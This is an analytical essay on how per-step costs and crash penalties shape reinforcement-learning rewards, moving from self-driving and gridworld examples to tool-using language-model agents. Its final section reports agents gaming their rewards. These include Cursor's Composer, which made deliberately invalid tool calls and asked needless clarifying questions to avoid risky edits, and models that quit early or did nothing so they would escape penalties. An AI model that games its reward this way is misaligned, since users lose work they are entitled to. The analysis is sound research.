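| Highway | Reward for speed and overtaking | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Racing game | Reward for speed | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

Knox and colleagues print −515.71 for the crash in the crowd task, but their formula gives −2,342, which also matches their later results.

Per-step costs do little to explain why most of these rewards don't rank the crash below parking. Only the crowd and junction rewards rank it lower, and both have a per-step cost and no reward for progress. The roundabout reward also has a per-step cost, but without it the crash would still return 614 and the parked car 0. Four of the other rewards have no penalty for time or idleness.

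In those four, the reward for progress is the cause. Suppose a car receives a reward of w per metre on a route of length L, and the penalty for crashing is D. Crashing halfway then returns wL/2 − D, which is better than parking whenever D is less than wL/2. The city reward for distance gives 500 for the first half of a 1 km trip, while the crash subtracts about 2. A fixed penalty large enough for a short trip can be too small for a long one. Rewarding speed at every step has the same effect, because speed added up over time is distance.

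Penalties for idleness do matter in the remaining two city rewards. The one with a motion planner also rewards the car for keeping its distance from other vehicles, and a car parked on an empty road earns that reward in full. Without the penalty for driving too slowly, parking would return about 2,290, more than arriving. With the penalty, parking returns −3,711, less than crashing. Cutting the penalty to a third would raise the return for parking to about 290, more than crashing but less than arriving.

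Under the other reward, the parked car earns 0.25 per step because its speed is only partly wrong. The calculation assumes that the rule against stopping ends the episode after 10 seconds. Without this rule, the parked car's total reward would exceed the crash's after four minutes. Both designers had a good reason to discourage idling, but neither reward made crashing score lower than idling.

Under a per-step cost, a car that waits ten seconds for a pedestrian loses ten seconds' worth of reward that it can't recover. Under a progress reward without discounting or a deadline, the car loses nothing by waiting, since it can still collect the reward for the remaining metres. A progress reward alone can make a risky trip worthwhile, but it gives the car no reason to hurry once it has set out.

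### How safe the rewards require a car to be

Preferring a parked car to a certain crash is a low standard. To find how much risk each reward accepts, Knox and colleagues calculated its indifference point from the three returns:

$$p = \frac{\text{parked} - \text{crash}}{\text{arrival} - \text{crash}}$$

In their example, crashing returns −10, parking −5, and arriving 10. Driving and parking have the same expected return when the chance of arriving is 5/20, or 0.25, so driving has the higher expected return if the car completes more than one trip for every three crashes. They count a crashed trip as half a route. On a 1 km route, a car at the break-even point therefore drives 0.33 km on successful trips and 0.5 km on the failed one for each crash, or 0.83 km per collision.

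For the junction reward, the indifference point is 83%, or 0.11 km per collision. The crowd reward is the strictest, at 96%, but its routes are only 40 m long, so this comes to 1.02 km per collision. Knox and colleagues estimate that a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 crashes about 2,000 times less often than that. None of the nine rewards requires a car to drive more safely than such a driver. Seven would favour driving even if every trip ended in a crash, although one of these is for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

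The per-step cost in the junction task lowers the required success rate. Without it, the indifference point would be 10/11, or 91%, rather than the 83% calculated for a 20-second limit. At junctions where something blocks the car's view, the limit is 60 seconds, so parking loses 3 points instead of 1. If a crossing still takes four seconds, the indifference point falls to 65%, so the reward encourages riskier crossings where the car can see less.

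For a car that is already moving, the exchange formula gives the delay that counts as much as one failure under each of these two rewards. In the junction task, each step lasts 0.2 seconds, G is 1, and D is 10, so one failure counts as much as 1,100 steps, or 220 seconds of delay. Crossing one second sooner therefore raises the car's expected reward if it adds less than 1 in 220 to the chance of a collision. The crowd reward has no goal reward, and its collision penalty grows with speed. At the average speed of about 1.35 m/s, a collision counts as much as 39 minutes of delay.

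These figures describe the rewards, not how well the trained cars drove. Arriving earns more than crashing under all nine rewards, so a skilled car may drive far more safely than its reward requires if doing so loses it little reward. The calculations also rely on assumed speeds and route lengths, and omit the discounting that almost all the papers used in training. Different assumptions could change the exact distances, but not enough to close the gap with human drivers.

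Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every part of a driving reward in money, which would make the exchange rate explicit. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If an hour of a passenger's time is worth $20, saving that hour justifies at most a 1 in 580,000 chance of a death. At the same hourly rate, a collision and the lost arrival together cost about $1.20 under the junction reward.

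### Whether a realistic crash penalty would stop learning

The main objection to realistic crash penalties is that the car may get stuck in the local optimum of not moving. To require 2,000 km per collision, or about 100,000 trips per crash, the junction reward would need a crash penalty D of roughly 180,000 instead of 10. A beginner that crashes on half its attempts would then average about −90,000 per attempt, against −1 for staying parked.

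Knox and colleagues answer that the designer can start training from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or add temporary rewards to guide learning. They also point out that no fixed penalty suits the whole of training, because one low enough to let a beginner practise becomes too lenient as the car improves. They therefore propose setting the true penalty at a level acceptable in the real world, starting training with a smaller one, and gradually raising it to the true value. Once the penalty reaches that value, the best policy is the same as if the designer had used it from the start.

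The disagreement is partly about what a reward is for. If it is a tool for producing good behaviour, a low crash penalty is adequate as long as the car learns to drive carefully. Knox and colleagues treat the reward as a statement of what the designer wants, which shouldn't change to suit the learner. All eight research groups that described their reward design to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their rewards by trial and error. A penalty chosen this way may work for one algorithm and length of training but permit too much risk when a better algorithm finds the fast routes that the first one missed.

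Knox and colleagues' proposal still needs testing, and they list as future work an experiment showing that agents can learn from rewards that pass their checks. Raising the penalty gradually also requires good timing, because a car that faces the full penalty before it can drive well enough has the same incentive to stay parked as if the full penalty had applied from the start.

### Driving rewards since 2025

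*Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) describes a car blocked by a stationary obstacle. A human driver would wait as long as necessary, but the car's accumulated penalty for not progressing can exceed the penalty for a collision, so it may score better by driving into the obstacle. The roundabout reward deducts 1 point per second of waiting and 10 points for a collision, so the waiting penalty exceeds the collision penalty after about ten seconds. Under the junction reward, this would take 200 seconds, longer than any episode lasts.

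To allow long waits, Abouelazm and colleagues give no penalty when an episode runs out of time. They also penalize risk before a collision happens, based on the distances and movements of nearby vehicles. The collision penalty grows with speed, from half its maximum at a standstill to the full amount at top speed, so a car that can't avoid a crash can still reduce its penalty by braking. They keep a substantial weight on progress, warning that the car might otherwise learn to remain stationary.

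At junctions without traffic lights, their reward reduced collisions by 21% on average compared with other rewards. The cars also made more progress along their routes, so a reward can reduce collisions without making cars drive less. Because the reward differs from the others in several ways, it's unclear how much the lenient treatment of timeouts contributed.

Several other recent reward functions reward progress and have no per-step cost. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) rewards distance and speed, penalizes drifting from the lane centre, and adds a final reward or penalty depending on how the drive ends. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle, and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. On these final rewards alone, driving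 scores higher than parking if the car arrives more than 29% of the time and otherwise hits vehicles, or more than 37.5% of the time and otherwise hits pedestrians. The additional rewards for speed and progress increase driving's advantage.

It also matters whether a collision ends the drive. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), simulated cars learn by driving among copies of themselves. They receive 1 for reaching a goal and lose 0.75 for each collision, but continue driving afterward. A car that collides once and then arrives scores 0.25, which is better than parking, but a second collision lowers the total to −0.5.

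*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) varies the collision penalty at random during training. A car earns 0.25 for each waypoint it reaches and loses C(1 + 0.1v) for hitting another vehicle at v metres per second, where C ranges from 0 to 1. At 10 m/s, the penalty for a collision is smaller than the reward for one waypoint if C is below 0.125, which happens about one time in eight. A collision ends the drive only if C is at least 0.5, so a car with a lower C can keep collecting waypoints afterwards. A small reward for moving at 2.5 m/s or more discourages idling, but a car has to move for at least 1,000 steps to earn as much from it as from a single waypoint.

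*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) avoids rewarding progress made just before a crash. It scores driving in stretches of 32 steps, or 3.2 seconds. If the car collides or strays more than half a metre off the drivable area, the whole stretch scores −5, regardless of progress. The learning algorithm also counts no reward after that point, so the car loses any later reward. In a stretch without such a failure, unsafe or uncomfortable driving reduces the reward for progress but can't by itself make it negative, so the car still gains by moving when its driving is imperfect.

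Designers now have many ways to reward caution before a crash. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) covers work in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and lists rewards for keeping a safe time gap to the car ahead, penalties for an imminent collision, and small bonuses for every step without one. The per-step bonuses work like an alive bonus, so a parked car can collect them too.

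Balancing these terms remains difficult. *DriveMind* (2025) compares its method with fourteen others. One gives −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, so a parked car has the highest possible return. Another favours speed and overtaking, and its cars collide more often. A third produces comfortable but often overly cautious driving, which *DriveMind* attributes to its large safety penalties. Some of the methods use different learning algorithms, so the rewards may not explain all the differences.

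Leaving out the per-step cost doesn't make time free if the designer still discounts rewards. Suppose the rest of a drive is worth V. Waiting one step reduces that to γV, so the delay costs (1 − γ)V. This works like a per-step cost that rises with the reward still ahead. A car then gains from saving a step if doing so adds less than about

$$\frac{(1-\gamma)V}{V + D}$$

to its chance of crashing. With γ = 0.99, V = 20, and D = 5, this is 0.8% for each step. At ten steps per second, the car would accept roughly an 8% higher chance of crashing to arrive one second sooner.

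## How large the penalty should be

The robot can take a careful or a fast route to the door. It can also stay at the wall or drive straight into the nearest chair, and in either case it never reaches the door. Each of these four behaviours has the highest return for some range of the per-step cost c.

### From idling to a deliberate crash

As before, reaching the door gives a reward of 1, a collision gives a reward of −100, and γ is 1. The careful route takes 40 steps and succeeds 98% of the time, while the fast route takes 10 steps and succeeds 90% of the time. An idle robot waits until the 200-step time limit, and the nearest chair is two steps away.

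| Per-step cost | Idle | Careful route | Fast route | Deliberate crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | −200c | −1.02 − 40c | −9.1 − 10c | −100 − 2c |
| 0.001 | −0.2 | −1.06 | −9.11 | −100.002 |
| 0.05 | −10 | −3.02 | −9.6 | −100.1 |
| 1 | −200 | −41.02 | −19.1 | −102 |
| 20 | −4,000 | −801.02 | −209.1 | −140 |

Idling is best when c is below about 0.0064. The careful route is best from there up to 0.269, and the fast route from 0.269 up to 11.4. Above 11.4, the robot does best by crashing on purpose.

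Raising the cost never makes the best policy longer. Each increase reduces a short policy's return less than a long one's, so once the short policy has the higher return, it keeps it. As c rises here, the best policy's length falls from 200 steps to 40, 10 and then 2, while the share of episodes that reach the door goes from 0% to 98%, 90% and then 0%. A designer who sees arrivals increase after raising c therefore can't assume that raising it again will help.

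Different quantities set the three boundaries. For a route that takes n steps and succeeds with probability p, trying becomes better than idling at

$$c = \frac{(1-p)D - pG}{T - n}$$

Crashing on purpose, into a chair m steps away, becomes better than trying at

$$c = \frac{p(G+D)}{n - m}$$

The boundary between the careful and fast routes comes from the exchange-rate formula given earlier. The time limit affects only the lowest boundary, which falls from 0.0064 to 0.0028 if the designer doubles the limit to 400 steps. The distance to the nearest chair affects only the highest, which rises from 11.4 to 18.2 if that chair is five steps away instead of two. Doubling the collision penalty raises all three, to 0.019, 0.54 and 22.6. If the door is worth more than about 2.04, the careful route beats idling even without a per-step cost, so the designer doesn't need one.

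Discounting makes less difference than any of these changes. At γ = 0.99 the boundaries are about 0.013, 0.32 and 12, assuming collisions happen at the end of a route.

A designer should aim for the middle of the careful range instead of the smallest cost that gets the robot moving. The range's upper end is 42 times its lower end, but near either end the robot gains very little by choosing correctly. At c = 0.01, the careful route beats idling by only 0.58 on average, while a single collision changes the return by 101, so the robot would need roughly 2,400 crossings before that lead exceeded two standard errors. At c = 0.048, the careful route leads both idling and the fast route by 6.6, the largest lead it can have over both at once, and fewer than 20 crossings would meet the same threshold.

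### The living reward in a textbook grid

The best-known example of this pattern is a grid four squares wide and three high in *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. One inner square is a wall. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner. The top-right corner is an exit worth +1, and the square directly below it is an exit worth −1. Each move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips to the left or right of it 10% of the time each. An agent that bumps into a wall stays where it is. Every non-exit square gives a fixed "living reward", usually −0.04, which is a per-step cost of 0.04.

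Russell and Norvig describe how the best policy changes with the cost per step. Below a cost of 0.0221, the agent takes no risks. Between 0.0850 and 0.4278, it takes the shortest route to the +1 exit and risks slipping into the −1 exit. Above 1.6284, it heads for the nearest exit, even if it is worth −1. If each step earns a reward instead, the agent avoids both exits and collects the reward forever.

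The risk-free policy can look absurd. In the bottom-right corner, directly below the −1 exit, the agent pushes down against the outer wall until it slips left, which takes ten tries on average. Moving left on purpose would take about one step, but with a one-in-nine chance of slipping up into the −1 exit first. The agent stops pushing against the wall once the per-step cost exceeds 0.0221. Gao (2021) points out in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* that at the usual cost of 0.04, the policy is conservative but still leaves some risk of falling into the −1 exit.

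Russell and Norvig say that six other policies are best for other values of the living reward, and leave finding them as an exercise. AIMA Exercises' *Making Complex Decisions*, a copy of the textbook's problems, gives the hint that the value of any fixed policy is linear in the living reward, just as each behaviour's return was linear in the room example. Solving for where the best policy changes gives costs of 0, 0.0221, 0.0274, 0.0448, 0.0850, 0.4526, 0.7311, 1.5642 and 1.6497. These nine boundaries separate ten policies, which matches the textbook's count, but 0.4526 and 1.6497 differ slightly from the textbook's printed values of 0.4278 and 1.6284.

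The ranges below are for an agent that begins in the starting square. Two of the boundaries are missing because they change only the agent's behavior in squares it would not reach from there.

| Per-step cost | Chance of ending at +1 | Average number of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.0274 | 100% | 7.7 |
| 0.0274 to 0.0850 | 98.6% | 6.7 |
| 0.0850 to 0.4526 | 97.3% | 6.4 |
| 0.4526 to 0.7311 | 96.4% | 6.3 |
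| 0.7311 to 1.5642 | 81.1% | 5.9 |
| 1.5642 to 1.6497 | 20.6% | 5.1 |
| Above 1.6497 | 11.0% | 5.0 |

The success rate hardly changes as the per-step cost rises more than twentyfold, from 0.03 to 0.7. As the cost rises further, the rate falls from 96% to 11%, although the average journey gets only 1.3 moves shorter. At a cost of 1.5642, an arbitrarily small increase cuts the success rate from 81% to 21%. A designer who tried costs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 would see almost no harm and might conclude that the exact size doesn't matter.

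Unlike in the robot's room, no positive cost makes idling best in this grid, because it has no time limit.

Different editions of the textbook print different thresholds. They also apply the reward differently. In the newer version, the final move into an exit carries no step cost. Hahsler solves this version in *MDP* and finds a starting value of 0.745 instead of 0.705. Every policy that reaches an exit saves exactly one step's cost under the new rule, so the ranking of these policies stays the same and the rule change can't explain the different thresholds.

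### Choosing the numbers by linear programming

Sowerby and colleagues used the same grid to ask which rewards make a given policy easiest to learn. They first generated about ten million reward functions by giving each square a random reward between −1 and 1. Only 5,000 of these, or one in 2,000, made the target policy optimal. Even among those 5,000, Q-learning reached the target policy much faster under some than others.

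They then replaced the random search with linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints. For a fixed policy, the value of each action is a weighted sum of the rewards for an ordinary step, the goal and the "lava" (the −1 exit). The weights depend only on how often the agent can expect to visit each kind of square. The program finds the three rewards, each between −1 and 1, that maximize δ, the smallest margin in any square between the value of the target action and that of any alternative. Applying the same idea to the single number c gives c = 0.048 in the room.

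The program also requires the target policy to stay optimal under a smaller discount factor than the one the agent uses. Sowerby and colleagues reason that learning algorithms converge faster when they don't have to look far ahead, so a good reward should make the right action best even for a short-sighted agent. They use "subjective discount" to mean the smallest discount factor at which the target policy is still optimal. Random search lowered it to about 0.55, and the linear program lowered it to almost zero.

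| Reward function | Step | Goal | Lava | Correct preferences in 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | −0.04 | 1 | −1 | 83,666 |
| Linear program | −0.0223 | 0.6119 | −1 | 88,364 |

The counts are averages over 100 runs. With the program's rewards, the agent preferred a wrong action on 29% fewer steps. The step cost fell by 44%, but the goal reward fell too. The step cost fell by only 31% relative to the difference between the two exits' rewards, which determines how the agent trades time against risk. The textbook's numbers were still not far off, and because two rewards changed at once, the smaller step cost may not explain the faster learning.

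Sowerby and colleagues also ran the program for a range of subjective discounts. Agents learned best at an intermediate value, not the smallest, which complicates the theory behind the program.

The method needs a designer who already knows the right action in every square, and such a designer could program the agent to take it. *Tiered Reward* (2022) requires less knowledge. It starts from a partial ordering that ranks a policy higher if it reaches good states sooner and more often and stays out of bad states longer. It then gives a family of rewards whose best policies are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is better in one of these respects without being worse in another. In the robot's room, the ordering rules out the deliberate crash, because an idle robot reaches the door just as rarely and never hits a chair. But it can't rank idling, the careful route and the fast route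 against each other, so the designer still has to decide how many crashes to accept for each minute saved.

### Three penalties in a maze

On larger problems, designers usually try several penalty sizes and compare the results. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) ran a small test of this kind in *When a Robot Is More Capable Than a Human*. They used Maze2D, where the agent steers a ball through a maze by accelerating it. The agent learned from 800 demonstrations by an expert that could use only a tenth of the available acceleration, so the agent could finish much faster than the expert.

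A network estimated how close each state was to the goal, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the agent's reward at each step was the change in this estimate. Li and colleagues tested three sizes of per-step cost to see whether the agent would find faster routes.

| Per-step cost | Average episode length |
|---|---|
| None | 112 |
| 0.001 | 112 |
| 0.01 | 111 |
| 0.1 | 119 |

None of the costs helped noticeably. The one-step improvement at 0.01 is probably noise, since the paper gives its own method's average as 100, 101 and 103 in different places.

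A penalty of 0.1 per step might do harm because it adds up to far more than the progress rewards. If the network's estimates stay fixed, those rewards add up to the episode's final estimate minus its first, so they can't total more than about 1. Over 112 steps, a penalty of 0.1 adds up to 11.2, roughly eleven times that maximum, while 0.01 adds up to 1.1 and 0.001 to 0.1.

The smaller penalties seem to have failed for a different reason. The network learned to give low estimates to places the expert had never visited, including any shortcuts. A step cost gives the agent a reason to hurry but no information about where a shorter route might be. Li and colleagues instead propose a method that fills in estimates for unfamiliar places between familiar ones on the agent's own path, which brought the average down to 101.

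The average episode lengths also mix route length with failure rate, because an episode that never reached the goal ran to the limit of 400 steps and counted as 400. The increase from 112 to 119 could mean that the agent took slightly longer routes, or that it failed in about 2.4% more of its episodes. Failure also didn't end an episode early, so the test could not have revealed death-seeking, one of Li and colleagues' objections to time penalties.

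Average episode length would be a misleading way to choose c in the robot's room. Counting only the steps actually taken makes the deliberate crash look best, at 2 steps. Counting every failure as 200 steps fixes that, but it makes the fast route look better than the careful one, at 29 steps against 43, even though the fast route hits five times as many chairs. A designer comparing values of c should report the shares of episodes that end in arrival, collision and timeout, and the length of the successful ones. The designer should also separate timeouts in which the agent stood still from those in which it tried and got lost. The boundaries in the room run from 0.0064 to 11.4, so a designer who knows little about the task should multiply c by a constant factor from one trial to the next. A factor of ten would put two trials, 0.01 and 0.1, inside the careful range.

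### A beginner needs a larger penalty

These calculations all assume a robot that already drives well. Suppose that, early in training, the only route the robot knows takes 40 steps and succeeds 30% of the time. An attempt returns −69.7 − 40c, which is better than idling only if c is above 0.436 and worse than a deliberate crash if c is above 0.797. The skilled robot takes the careful route only if c is between 0.0064 and 0.269, so no single cost works for both the untrained and the skilled robot.

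A cost of 0.1 is fine for the skilled robot but leaves the beginner idle at the wall. A cost of 0.6 makes the beginner practise, but once it becomes skilled and finds the fast route, it will take that route and hit a chair in one crossing out of ten.

The next table shows the costs at which trying is the best choice for robots of different skill, if the 40-step route is the only one.

| Success rate | Costs at which trying is best |
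|---|---|
| 10% | None |
| 30% | 0.436 to 0.797 |
| 50% | 0.309 to 1.33 |
| 70% | 0.183 to 1.86 |
| 90% | 0.057 to 2.39 |
| 98% | 0.0064 to 2.60 |

At a 10% success rate, no per-step cost works. The robot idles while c is below 0.505 and crashes on purpose above it. Trying is best at some cost only if

$$p > \frac{D\,(n-m)}{(G+D)(T-m)}$$

which comes to 19% here. Below that, raising the penalty can only replace one useless behaviour with another, and the designer has to make the task easier first, for example by starting the robot closer to the door.

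A longer time limit can partly replace a larger per-step cost. With 400 steps instead of 200, the minimum success rate falls to about 9.5%, and the 30% beginner starts trying at a cost of 0.194 instead of 0.436. Any cost between 0.194 and 0.269 then suits both the beginner and the skilled robot. However, idle episodes take twice as long, and the real robots that Vasan and colleagues trained sometimes reached their goals by accident less often when the limit was longer. Discounting also removes most of the benefit. At γ = 0.99, doubling the limit raises the total cost of idling by only 13%.

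These figures compare whole policies, with the beginner's success rate held fixed. A learning algorithm instead makes many small adjustments, some of which may improve the robot's driving before others teach it to stay put. The robot can therefore learn to cross at a penalty the table rules out, or give up after a run of collisions at a penalty the table allows. The ranges show which behavior earns more reward at each stage.

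### Changing the penalty during training

If the beginner and the expert need different costs, the designer can start with a high cost and lower it. In the room, one change might be enough. The designer could begin at 0.5, which makes the beginner with a 30% success rate try, and switch to 0.25 once the robot succeeds 60% of the time. A cost of 0.25 is then just high enough to make trying better than idling, but low enough that the skilled robot will still prefer the careful route. Above a 92% success rate, the designer could lower the cost again to 0.05, near the middle of the careful range.

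Timing matters more than the exact numbers. If the designer cuts the cost to 0.25 when the robot still succeeds only half the time, idling becomes the better choice again and the robot may stop practising. Linking the change to the measured success rate is safer than linking it to a fixed number of training steps, because the robot learns much faster in some runs than in others.

An alternative is to keep the per-step cost fixed and change the failure penalty, as Knox and colleagues propose for driving. With c = 0.04, which suits the skilled robot, the 30% beginner will try only if the collision penalty is below about 9.6. The penalty must also be above about 4.1, or the beginner will crash on purpose to stop the per-step cost. Knox and colleagues' proposal doesn't mention the danger of starting with too small a penalty, which arises only because of the per-step cost. The designer can then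 raise the penalty as the robot improves, reaching the full 100 once it succeeds about 93% of the time.

Lowering c and raising D both make the penalty for time large relative to the penalty for failure at the start of training, and small by the end. Lowering c keeps the collision penalty at its true value throughout, while raising D avoids very large losses early in training, when collisions are frequent.

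Either way, the robot may keep habits from the early stage, as Kwiatkowski and colleagues' walkers did after their reward changed. A robot that spends its first weeks under a large time penalty might learn to pass close to the chairs. The designer should check that the collision rate falls once the penalty is reduced.

If an algorithm learns from stored experience and its memory holds rewards with the old cost already subtracted, it will train on a mixture of two tasks after the cost changes. The designer can avoid this by storing the reward without the cost and subtracting the current c whenever the algorithm replays a step. The value estimates will still take time to adjust. After a cut from 0.5 to 0.25, the robot will at first put the cost of a 40-step crossing at 20 instead of 10.

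A schedule is harder to plan when the rest of the reward changes during training. Li and colleagues make this point about their maze agent, whose progress reward comes from a network that is still learning. A step cost that is small compared with the progress reward in one week of training may outweigh it in another.

### Wrong reward or failed learning

Before changing the penalty at all, the designer should find out whether the penalty is at fault. *Q-Learning Lab*, the teaching exercise in which agents ended up in a pit, shows how easily one can get this wrong. Its grid has a goal worth 10, eight steps from the start, and a pit only four steps away. The step cost is 0.1 and γ is 0.95. Going to the goal is worth

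$$0.95^7 \times 10 - 0.1\,(1 + 0.95 + \dots + 0.95^6) = 6.38$$

If students set the pit's reward to R, going to the pit is worth 0.857R − 0.285. The two destinations are worth the same at R = 7.774, so the pit is better only above that value.

| Pit reward | Value of going to the pit | Best policy | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.0 | Goal | Pit in 10 of 10 runs |
| 20 | 16.86 | Pit | Pit in 10 of 10 runs |

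The two cases look the same from the agents' behavior alone. At 20, that behavior is optimal under the reward, so more training would only reinforce it. At 5, the agents have failed to learn, because they fall into the nearer pit before they can discover the goal. Ekkachai Jueng, who wrote the exercise, at first mistook the failure to learn at 5 for the problem at 20.

Raising the step cost in response to the failure at 5 would make things worse. The goal is four steps further away than the pit, so a higher step cost penalizes reaching the goal more than reaching the pit. Above a cost of about 0.85, the pit becomes the best destination even at a reward of 5, which adds a reward problem to the training problem. With the exercise's original pit reward of −10, the step cost would have to reach about 4.9 to make the pit the best destination.

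The designer can tell the two cases apart by comparing the learned policy with the computed optimum, as described earlier for idle agents. If the reward is at fault, the boundaries above show which number to change.

Several actions are often equally good, so *Q-Learning Lab* counts a learned action as correct if it is one of the best. By this measure, agents trained with the original rewards for 50,000 episodes agreed with the best policy in 98.5% of squares on average. The disagreements were in squares far from the start that the agents rarely visited, so they are weak evidence of how an agent will behave on its usual route.

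When a problem is too large to solve exactly and every step has a cost, the designer should calculate or simulate the returns of driving fast and of hitting the nearest obstacle, as well as those of driving carefully and idling. If careful driving has the highest return of the four and the trained robot still idles at the wall, a higher per-step cost may help it practise, as long as the designer lowers the cost again afterwards.

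## Step costs and inaction in language-model agents

A per-step cost can get the robot in the room moving because idling doesn't end its episode. A language model that uses tools can end its episode at any time by writing a final answer, so a per-step cost increases its incentive to stop after one step with nothing done.

### Tokens, tool calls and turns

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To read a file or search the web, it writes a tool call, which is a request that other software carries out. *Learning When Not to Act* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines a turn as one cycle in which the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and reasons further.

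A designer can penalize each token, tool call or turn, and the choice affects what the model learns. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model from the company Cursor that can make several tool calls in one action. A model that makes ten calls at once would be penalized ten times under a per-call penalty but only once under a per-turn penalty.

*ASTRA* (2026), a method for training tool-using agents, ends an episode when the model stops calling tools or reaches a limit on turns or length. Suppose that success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and each turn costs c. An attempt takes n turns and succeeds with probability p, while giving up takes one turn. Trying has the higher return only if

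$$c < \frac{p}{n-1}$$

If a 30-turn attempt succeeds 20% of the time, trying returns more than giving up only when the step cost is below 0.0069. At a step cost of 0.01, trying returns −0.1 and giving up returns −0.01. This is termination bias, since the agent can quit at any step to avoid further costs. The step cost therefore has to stay below a maximum, whereas in the robot's room it had to exceed a minimum before the robot would try.

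### How these agents idle

Some agents stop early. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that quit its assigned research project after four turns, or about 65 seconds. It had proposed a hypothesis but written no experiment code, and it received a reward of 0.

Other agents declare the task done too soon. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), an agent building a C compiler submitted its work as final with 778 of 780 visible tests passing. The scoring was all or nothing, so the agent received zero. Both cases come from evaluations, so they don't show that a step cost caused the early stop.

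Cursor trains its Composer model on the reactions of real users, updating it as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two ways the model learned to avoid negative rewards. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because the reward did not penalize code it hadn't written. When left unchecked, this behaviour sharply reduced how often it edited code. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid calls as negative examples and the second by changing the reward.

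Designers still have good reasons to limit the number of steps. *Termination Lag* (2026) tested agents' code after every step and found that the agents often kept working after they had solved the task. The extra steps use computing time and can break working code.

### The inaction trap

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, samples several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails and receives 0, the model learns nothing from the group. On a chain of file operations in *RLVP*, this happened in 65% of updates when only the outcome was rewarded. Adding a penalty for bad conduct can give the failed attempts different scores, but the attempt that did the least may score best.

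*RLVP* is for agents that make phone calls on a user's behalf, for example to settle a billing dispute with a bank. Such an agent might succeed by skipping a required authentication step or calling outside business hours. The method therefore checks each action against fixed rules. It applies a penalty of λ to the tokens of an action that breaks a rule, and a credit of β to the tokens of one that fulfils a required step. It scales these rewards separately from the outcome reward before combining them.

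The main experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on system-administration and customer-service tasks. The models had to follow rules, such as reading a file before changing it. Models trained only on the outcome solved the tasks but broke rules in nearly every episode. With the full method, violations fell almost to zero and success stayed high.

On TerminalBench, where an agent issues real shell commands, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 0.66 violations per episode with the penalty and 3.71 without it. The model had not become passive, since it took about 13 productive actions per episode with the penalty and 4 without it. But it solved only about one task in ten either way, so the effect on more capable agents is uncertain.

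These figures suggest how small the penalty must be if a designer simply adds it to the outcome reward. An agent that succeeds 12% of the time and commits 3.7 violations per attempt does better by quitting once the penalty per violation exceeds about 0.033 of the reward for a success.

The test that isolated the inaction trap used a 30-billion-parameter model and theorem proving in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The model received a penalty for each proof step that caused an error, but no reward for completing a proof. It could avoid every penalty by attempting nothing, and success collapsed in all three runs. When the model also received credit for progress, two of three runs still collapsed and the third reached full success. Three other reward schemes, all without penalties, avoided collapse in every run.

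A poorly chosen rule can have the same effect. On a benchmark of airline customer service, general rules such as confirming before a call led the model to avoid the risky calls altogether. The designers prevented this collapse by using rules from the airline's procedures and phasing them out early, but the model still did no better on average than with the outcome reward alone.

*RLVP* therefore recommends keeping the outcome reward as the main incentive and penalizing "commission, never omission". A penalty should apply to a specific, checkable action, such as deleting a database. If every unproductive step is penalized, the agent can avoid the penalty by taking no steps. The paper also recommends rewarding the correct action and demonstrating it early in training, since an agent can't learn from a reward it never receives.

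### A penalty for learning nothing new

Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, penalize unproductive steps. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, where agents often repeat commands that have already failed. In one episode, an agent trained without the penalty picked up a mug it had to cool, then kept trying to go to the sink where it already stood. The simulator returned "Nothing happens" on 31 of the episode's 50 steps.

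Their algorithm stores every distinct observation in an episode. After each action, it compares the new observation with the stored ones, word for word:

$$r^{\text{repeat}}_t = \begin{cases} -k & \text{if the new observation is already stored} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A new observation goes into the store but earns no bonus, so the agent gains nothing by seeking novelty for its own sake. The total penalty over an episode is k times the number of repeated observations, and Dupty and colleagues set k to 1/40 of the reward for success.

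Their argument that this teaches an agent which actions are possible depends on two assumptions. The first is that every impossible action produces the same message, so after one failure the agent incurs a penalty for any other impossible action, even one it hasn't tried. The second is that a failed action changes nothing, so the agent loses no information by avoiding it.

Dupty and colleagues trained two agents that differed only in the penalty, with one run each. The table shows the agents' results after 100 training steps. Unless marked otherwise, they were tested in scenes like those used for training.

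| Measure | No penalty | k = 1/40 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 39.1% | 57.8% |
| Success rate in new scenes | 34.4% | 52.3% |
| Steps that repeated an observation | 59.3% | 37.0% |
| Episodes in which the agent found the object | 76.6% | 87.5% |
| Impossible actions after the first, per episode | 9.87 | 4.65 |

After 300 training steps, the penalized agent reached 94.0% in ALFWorld, against 90.6% for the best earlier method in the comparison. In WebShop, a simulated online store, it reached 78.3% against 67.1%. Dupty and colleagues took the earlier methods' scores from other papers, so these gaps are weaker evidence than the controlled comparison. A penalty of 1/10 of the success reward made training unstable, and a penalty of 1/100 made no difference.

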